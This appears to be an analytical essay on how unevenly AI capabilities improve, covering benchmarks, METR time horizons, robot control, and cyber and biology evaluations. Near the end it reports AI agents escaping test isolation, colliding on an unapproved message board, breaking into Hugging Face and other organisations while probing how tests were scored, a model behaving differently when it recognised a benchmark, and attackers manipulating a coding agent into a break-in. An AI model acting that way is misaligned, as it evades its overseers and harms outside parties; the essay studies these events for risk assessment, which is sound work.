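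Everyday common sense is harder to track because most of the evidence comes from single questions. In February 2026, many people asked language models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the company Opper found that 42 of 53 models recommended walking when each was asked once. According to R&D World, a later preprint by Yubo Li and colleagues found that the short distance influenced the answers of six open models between 8.7 and 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car. A published comment from IBM attributed the wrong answers to the ambiguity of the question as well as the models' reasoning.

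The preprint is better evidence than the viral question because it tests for the tendency behind the mistake, which is to follow a surface cue. A developer can correct the answer about the car wash within days of seeing it on social media. A fix for the tendency would also have to prevent mistakes about a bicycle repair shop or a vet, and testing it would require new examples that nobody had posted online.

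Some lasting weaknesses are probably low priorities. When a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run and stopped it after a few seconds, it reported a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a known issue and guessed that it might take another year to fix. The voice model had no tool for starting a timer. Engineers have long known how to build timers, so the estimate is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of the problem's difficulty.

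Using a computer is much more valuable commercially, yet progress has been slow recently on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks that an agent completes by operating a computer. thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89% on OSWorld 2.1 with credit for partly finished tasks, and 55% when only complete success counts. The best earlier Claude model scored 87% and 53%.

The difference between 89% and 55% is about what the chain argument predicts. If every task had five parts, each with an independent 89% chance of success, an agent would complete 0.89⁵, or 56%, of the tasks. Real tasks don't divide into equal, independent parts, but the example shows how an agent can succeed at most parts and still fail many whole tasks. It also suggests that whole-task scores could rise quickly, since an agent with a 97% chance of success on each part would complete 86% of the tasks.

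Other results in the same release changed even less. On a benchmark of legal work, Anthropic's best score rose from 6.4% to 7.2%, while Astra scored 8.6%. On PaperArena, a test that uses scientific papers, R&D World reports that the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for people with doctorates. These weaknesses may fade soon, but the results so far don't support a rule that AI systems master every benchmark within a year.

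### Robot control

Robot control matters more to the buffer claim than clocks do, because a system that can't handle equipment needs a person for laboratory work. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models on simulated and real robots for Anthropic. The models could set the forces at the joints directly, write a program to do it, train a controller from scratch, or give high-level commands to an already trained controller.

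Models mostly failed when they controlled robots directly. In simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, they succeeded with a robot arm between 0% and 5.5% of the time. None of them ever got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. The researchers paused the simulator while the models generated commands, because controlling legs in real time would take about 83 commands a second and current models produce 0.2 to 0.4. The models did much better with a ready-made controller. Berman and colleagues conclude that a model's score depends as much on the robot and how it is controlled as on the model.

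Newer models generally did better. A combined score across robots and tasks rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. But some skills got worse, so a weakness that has faded in one model can return in the next. When invisible walls blocked the way to a goal, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 3%, although Opus 4.7 was much better at noticing and correcting incomplete turns.

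In November, Anthropic made a stronger claim, reporting "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.1, released about ten weeks earlier, scored 27.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 beat most AI systems built specifically for robots, and it published video of robots controlled by the model solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap.

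These are the developer's own results. They come from a different benchmark than the July tests, so the 5.5% and 64.9% scores are not directly comparable. In June, Anthropic had written about its robot-dog experiments that language models were "far from" having solved robotics, and the models still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

The most important claim in the announcement for this subject is that the improvement extends to robot tasks on which Fable 5.2 has "never explicitly been trained", in the words thezvi quotes. If that means what it appears to mean, a skill spread into the physical world without targeted work, which would favour the "deep" explanation of the general factor. But a model that was never "explicitly" trained on the test tasks may still have trained on simulated physics, robot software or similar tasks. An outside group could check the claim by inventing new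 robot tasks after the model's release. Berman and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by inventing a pinball game that none of their models had seen. Every model did poorly when operating the flippers directly.

### Which weaknesses get counted

The fast and slow cases are both biased samples. The fast cases come mostly from benchmarks that many developers were trying to beat, and developers put less effort into weaknesses that no benchmark measures. Benchmarks also tend to test tasks with quick, clear answers, where reinforcement learning works best. So weaknesses in general probably take longer to fix than those measured by famous benchmarks typically do.

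Recent closing times are also short because recent benchmarks have not existed for long. A benchmark that launched in March 2026 couldn't have produced a closing time longer than eight months by November. If half of the tests launched that March closed within six months and the other half took ten years, a list of completed cases made in November would contain only short ones. The closing times in the ARC series (five years, eleven months and six months) are somewhat biased in this way, because the third version would not yet appear in the sequence if it were still unsolved. A fair estimate has to include the unresolved cases and record how long each has lasted so far.

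Lists of what AI still can't do have the opposite bias. They leave out weaknesses that have already disappeared, so they make weaknesses seem to last longer than they usually do. Suppose that every year ten weaknesses appear that last one year and one appears that lasts ten years. After a decade, a list of current weaknesses will contain ten of each kind. Half the weaknesses on the list will be long-lived, even though only one in eleven of those that appear is.

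The choice of questions in a benchmark can make a weakness look larger at launch and later progress look faster. Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models could already answer. In an extreme case, a model might have a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. If only the 500 or so it gets wrong are kept, it scores zero at launch, but it will score about 50% on a retake without having learned anything. Real models are more consistent than that, so the effect is smaller, but a near-zero launch score still depends partly on the choice of questions.

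### High scores without the ability

A system can saturate a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. For example, *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from an AI lab at Cognizant, describes a specialised model with only 75 million weights that the lab's researchers trained from scratch on ARC puzzles. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on a single chip. The model solved about 76% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI's first version, but only about 17% of those in the second.

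That narrow model can't hold a conversation or write a program, but on a test of general intelligence it reached a score that far larger models had failed to reach for years. Its designers supplied some of the ability by building the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model. A large language model with the same score may have solved the puzzles in a more general way, but we can't tell from the score alone.

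Exams raise the same difficulty in medicine. The AI Index cites a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, which found that nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. A model that answers every exam question correctly has overcome one weakness, but it may still fail when a patient leaves out the important symptom or a record contains somebody else's test results.

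Low scores can also be misleading. On Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, which simulates running a small business, Fable 5.2 did worse than the lab expected. thezvi relays the lab's explanation that the model recognised the benchmark, suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps, and placed small, cautious orders. Some of the result reflects how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested. But the model also paid 40% more for its stock and had trouble with memory, which caution alone doesn't obviously explain.

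## Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

Most benchmark questions take a person minutes. Building a weapon, or keeping a rogue AI system running while people try to shut it down, would take weeks or months of connected work. A model that answers short questions perfectly may still be harmless if it fails at long projects. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that AI agents often seemed to have more trouble with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

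### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable times. Each model tries every task six times, and METR's staff look for runs in which the model got the score without doing the work.

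Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = σ(β (log₂ h − log₂ t))

- P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the same logistic function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is 50%. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so a task twice as long has 1.8 times the odds of failure.

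METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). Those two points imply a β of about 0.56. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. The success rate that matters depends largely on whether an attacker can retry undetected.

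Even if retries go undetected, they help less than a 50% success rate suggests. In METR's results for tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of these tasks. With repeated attempts, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on only about two thirds.

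### From an hour to a working week

The longest 50% horizon rose from about an hour in early 2025 to about a working week in autumn 2026, but METR changed its set of tasks twice in that period.

| Model | Original tasks (2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | New tasks (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 60 min | – |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1 h 32 min | – | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 1 h 50 min | – | – |
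| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 h | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | at least 16 h | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | about a working week |

In AXRP's podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein set out to explain the original figure for Opus 4.5. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, although the model was the same, and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's almost unchanged. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

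The figures become much less certain as the horizons get longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, explains that the interval is wide because the suite had few very long tasks, METR had more often guessed how long those take humans, and the best models were close to completing every task. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the Mythos Preview figure is only a lower limit.

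METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. The figure for Astra is third-hand, from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. As a rough check, if a working week means 40 hours, horizons doubled 1.7 times in the seven months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Astra, or about once every four months. But the two models were measured on different sets of tasks, and the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the actual doubling time could be very different.

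A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month pace METR found for 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay about the January figures, predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. If the November figure is right, the slowdown had not yet started. Cotra's forecast was also too low. In January 2026 she expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. Few people follow these measurements more closely than Cotra, so her experience is a reason to doubt the warning premise.

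### What a hundredfold lag means

The tasks in this series mostly involve software, and horizons for other work can be far shorter or far longer. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of each. People completed about 73% of the computer tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems of the time completed a little over 40%. But AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

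METR used published scores on nine benchmarks to compare time horizons in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Science questions, mathematics competitions and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling the distance or time between failures about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth had clearly become slower than exponential.

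Suppose the leading domain has a horizon of 40 hours and another has one hundredth of that, 24 minutes. The lagging domain then needs log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings to reach 40 hours. How long that takes depends on the pace:

| Horizon as a share of the leader's | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each | At 20 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fortieth | 5.3 | 19 months | 37 months | 106 months |
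| One hundredth | 6.6 | 24 months | 46 months | 132 months |

The 24-month figure assumes that the lagging domain's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The same lag would last 11 years at the pace of Tesla's software, and indefinitely if progress stopped. METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains generally catch up or stagnate.

Even on the fast assumption, the lagging domain only reaches the leading domain's present level after 24 months. If the leading domain keeps the same pace, its horizon will grow another hundredfold in that time, to about two years of work, and the lagging domain's horizon will still be one hundredth as long. A particular harm may also require less than the leader's present level. If an eight-hour task in the lagging domain were enough, its horizon would need to double only 4.3 times, which takes about 16 months at the fast pace.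 That is less than the 18 months the developer in the earlier hypothetical example needed to notice a change and respond.

A lag can also have a simple cause, such as inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of the failed examples that OSWorld's designers examined. Toner describes a public experiment, AI Village, in which Google's Gemini blamed software bugs for an unresponsive button in its online shop when it was actually failing to click properly. Fixing such a fault could raise scores across a whole domain much faster than a steady doubling suggests, as happened with Mollick's slides. But METR points out that clicks may not explain the poor results on WebArena, another benchmark in the comparison, where models can read a web page's underlying structure. Steady doubling may also be too optimistic, given the slow recent progress on OSWorld 2.1.

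### Objections to the measure

For much of 2025, the reported horizons depended on very few tasks. That year's progress was in the range of one to four hours, where *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks. With 14 independent tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is too large for ranking two similar models. It affects the long-term trend less, because that trend covers tasks ranging from seconds to many hours.

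Another weakness is that METR treats each human completion time as exact, even when it comes from a few people or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

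A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. The choice of starting year affects the trend more. In January 2026 METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, though he couldn't test this. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they would be for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

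Equal increases in human time also may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes this objection to every measure of AI capability, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows how it applies to METR's measure. Fithian estimated from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks how difficulty for AI changes with human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

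If tasks in lagging domains follow the same pattern, a system stuck at three-minute tasks could reach half-hour tasks with very little improvement, and the first sign of change would come late. Fithian's data come from software tasks, so nobody knows whether the flat stretch exists in other domains.

The most important objection for the buffer claim is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. The people METR times also start each task without background knowledge. Someone who knows the project would usually be faster, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to less than two hours of an experienced employee's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

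METR rejects that reading. It says an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs, and it found in its own studies that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from the chart greatly exceed what AI does inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* does report success on only 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, though that was double the March rate. So the horizon is a poor measure of how much work AI can take over, but it may still show how fast AI is improving at the tasks METR tests.

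### Why some weaknesses may last

Toner gives four reasons to expect lasting unevenness in AI capabilities. The most familiar is that some results are hard to check. Reinforcement learning needs a score, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy worked. Another of her examples is planning a summer for several children, where parents have to combine information about camps, dates, reviews and friends into one plan. This isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to write a program that scores the plan.

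Other work depends on context that nobody has written down. A programmer can paste code into a model. One of Toner's colleagues, by contrast, manages research money through several awkward university websites, and some of the guidance she works from is out of date. She has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone. A model that learned all this for one university might have to learn it again for another.

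Toner's third reason is adversaries. Scientists who use a model in their own laboratory want it to succeed, but an agent on the open web encounters people who want it to fail. These people can hide instructions in a web page or message that make the agent work for them, an attack known as prompt injection.

The last reason is physical work. Machines can already mix some materials and measure their properties. But Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts, finds out why they don't quite work and builds them again. She doubts that an AI system without years of hands-on experience could advise him as well as a senior colleague can, even over a video call.

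Toner thinks AI is probably improving in many of these areas. A person working with a model can also make up for most of these weaknesses, since a malicious chemist can do the physical lab work and a dishonest employee already knows whom to call. The exception is dealing with adversaries, because defenders will try to stop an attack whoever carries it out.

### Tests of judgement

If checkable results drive progress, the recent acceleration should be greatest where checking is easy. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on these three measures. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are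 harder to check.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, doesn't quite fit Toner's explanation. It is also a programming test with automatic scoring, but progress on it did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not recently trained them for these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier results for comparison, so an acceleration may have gone undetected. If Epoch AI is right, an automatic check makes fast progress possible, but developers still have to work on the skill.

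Kinniment and colleagues tested judgement more directly. Their update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report of the results. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and performed worse than people.

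This supports Toner's first reason. Models that could finish a week of well-specified software work could not produce one evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use. But the weakness had shrunk. According to the same summary, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can pass that bar without being useful to METR, since the two findings would otherwise contradict each other. Faisal is less favourable, reporting that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work.

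Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations. He told MIT Technology Review that the models' poor results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and that researchers need to do much more work to understand them. The tasks provide little evidence about Toner's other reasons, since designing an evaluation doesn't require a model to resist an adversary or repair an instrument. The best recent evidence on physical work is the jump in Anthropic's robot scores, which suggests that this weakness may not last as long as the others.

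AI's weak judgement is less of an obstacle when people direct the research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a study in which METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. However, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

Judgement tasks are hard to check, which slows both training and testing. Slower training lengthens the closing time C, which supports the buffer claim, but slower testing lengthens the detection delay D, which weakens it. A program can score thousands of coding runs, but experts have to read each proposed evaluation and may disagree about it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Even for its automatically scored tasks, METR needs at least one to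 two weeks per model, and it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 months after adding Mythos Preview to its chart. Models that could design good evaluations might shorten the detection delay, but by then they would have largely overcome the weakness.

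## Dangerous skills in uneven systems

A model that designs poor evaluations may still be able to take over a company's computer network. Whether its weaknesses protect anyone depends on the harm, so the most direct evidence comes from tests and incidents in the domains where the harm would occur. Cyberattacks are the easiest to study because a whole attack can take place inside a simulated network. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, a newsletter post from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, points out that biological harm also requires physical work.

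### From half a chain to a whole one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates people would need 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

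| Model | Average steps | Complete attacks | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | none | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, April | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | – |

On short tasks that test one skill at a time, the models were much closer. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, about the same as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. We would expect this from the chain argument, because small differences at each step compound over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96.3% success rate per step would finish 30% of its attempts. Raising that rate by about two percentage points, to 98.4%, would double the share of complete attacks to 60%.

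The steps were probably not equally hard, though. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps. The three complete attacks account for 96 of them, which leaves an average of about 18 for the seven failures, not much more than Opus 4.6 averaged. If the steps had been equally hard, the failures would have averaged only about 12. So one or two steps near the middle may have been especially hard, and attempts that got past them tended to reach the end. Ten attempts are too few to establish this, but the example shows how little the average can reveal about complete attacks, which went from none to three while the average rose by six steps.

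The difference between three and six successes could also be chance. The results on the second network are more convincing evidence that the later version had improved. That network includes computers that control industrial equipment, and the April version never completed the attack on it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers. Within weeks, a newer version of the same model completed the attack in three attempts out of ten. An evaluator who tested models only at release would have missed the change.

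Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern in a narrower skill, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 41 already fixed flaws in a widely used browser component. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only the new model, Mythos Preview, went on to take full control of the component, which it did with 21 of the 41.

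AISI's networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders and few of the usual security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also did the first part of the attack for the model by giving it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. These results weaken the deficit premise for poorly protected targets but don't settle whether it holds for others.

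### Skills nobody trained for

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests that a dangerous skill can develop without its own training programme, so a developer's decision to start one cannot be relied on as a warning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model and a plan to give it first to organisations that maintain important software. It attributes the model's hacking ability to "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

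Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, comes closer to being a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes any such skill to general gains. Opus 5 still beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tests. It trailed Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, by much more in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. In *Claude Opus 5*, a post in his newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz makes the stronger claim that Anthropic deliberately avoided cyber training. He judges Opus 5 closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8 on the dangerous tasks.

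This favours Epoch AI's "deep" explanation of the general factor, which attributes it to a shared underlying ability. But finding flaws in programs is part of a programmer's ordinary work, so the two skills are closely related. The training experiments had already shown mathematics helping with coding, which is more surprising than coding helping with hacking. The result is therefore little evidence about whether better coding would improve a model's judgement in a laboratory. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data to check Anthropic's account.

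The Opus 5 case also bears on Aguirre's proposal to keep AI limited on purpose. Leaving out one kind of training may have delayed the more harmful half of the skill, but the skill as a whole still improved. Model size may also help explain the delay, since Mowshowitz suspects that the larger size of the Mythos models matters too. He thinks keeping a model smaller and avoiding cyber training "won't work for long".

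General improvement did not raise every harmful skill to a dangerous level. Anthropic tested whether a version of Opus 5 without safeguards could run a harmful influence campaign by itself, and found it well below the level of skill required. The model was good at hacking, so judging either skill by the other would have given the wrong answer.

When a skill can appear without anybody aiming for it, the warning has to come from testing. AISI was already struggling to make its tests keep pace with the models. Like METR, it estimates the length of task that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for cyber tasks, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every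 attempt, even though AISI had limited how much text the model could process. AISI is building harder tests with active defenders, but for a while its tasks were too easy to measure the limits of the best models.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The best published evidence on biological misuse by beginners is more reassuring, but also older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters turned off.

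Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no evidence that the models helped people complete all three.

But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and a separate group of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27.0% and 12.0%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is consistent with a moderate improvement or none, but makes a very large one unlikely.

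One weak step seems to have held back the people who used AI. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step except one, the final step of a task on which the models often gave wrong information. People with AI started sooner and got further, but they finished no more often. A benchmark of the individual steps would therefore have shown an advantage that the test of the final result did not.

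Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners were ill-equipped to correct the models' mistakes because they could not recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question the way an expert might. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task that enough people completed for the researchers to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI lost confidence that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

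The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials supplied, some tasks were simplified, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants couldn't ask anyone for help or study between sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

The age of the models matters most for the duration premise. The newest OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5, which became available partway through. Since then, the longest time horizon METR has measured on software tasks has grown from a few hours to about a working week. Nobody can say how much laboratory skill that increase implies, and a model with a longer horizon still can't show a beginner how to hold the equipment. But a trial from the summer of 2025 can't establish that the deficit has lasted until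 now.

### Experts with a model

Experts can supply the skills that beginners lack, so exercises with experts test the breadth premise more severely. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran planning exercises with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model. For reports that teams had produced with Claude Opus 5.5, the equivalent estimate was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2.

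The reports were not very good. None had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, with this model or any earlier one. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited research that had little to do with the problem and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

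The low feasibility scores support the deficit premise, all the more because experts were present to correct the model. But 16 hours is only two working days, and a group planning a serious attack could spend months. Some teams also had trouble with the software around the model, and Anthropic did not necessarily count these problems as a limit of the model itself. The time savings are also uncertain because they rest on graders' estimates and participants' opinions.

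The weakness has lasted through at least seven months of new models. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview in April, describes much the same faults. More than a dozen experts rated the model's helpfulness at a median of 2 out of 4. It saved them meaningful time, but it had trouble distinguishing workable approaches from unworkable ones and tended to propose complicated plans over practical ones. This is among the best evidence for the duration premise, because it concerns a dangerous domain and a skill that developers would like to improve for honest customers as well.

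A model that saves time can be dangerous even if it lacks good judgement. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes Anthropic's June exercise with Mythos 5. General biologists using the model scored as well as specialists in the relevant field, on work that graders estimated would otherwise take 72.5 working days. The figure for the newer Mythos 5.2 was far lower, at 15 days, so the exercises must have differed and the two figures can't be read as a trend. The newsletter also quotes Anthropic's assessment that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

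Poor judgement in a model therefore protects against some people more than others. A beginner is likely to follow a bad plan because they see nothing wrong with it. A well-resourced group can hire people to reject the bad plans and still benefit from a model that gets through weeks of reading in a day or two. The published exercises do not test such a group over a realistic period. Mowshowitz accepts that the latest improvement probably did not reach a dangerous level of capability, but he doubts that this kind of testing would show in advance when a later model will.

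### Agents in real systems

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR, which published an independent investigation in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

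The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that agents it was running itself had probably been responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Some of the tests dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a harmful software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters. The Associated Press reported the same month that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

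No person had asked the agents in these cases to attack outsiders, but an August incident was ordinary misuse. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions hackers who convinced Cursor, a coding agent, that a break-in was only a simulation, then used the agent to attack seven companies. A weakness in the agent helped the attackers, since a person with the same technical skill would probably have asked more questions. The case fits Morris and colleagues' earlier warning about systems with great skill and too little common sense.

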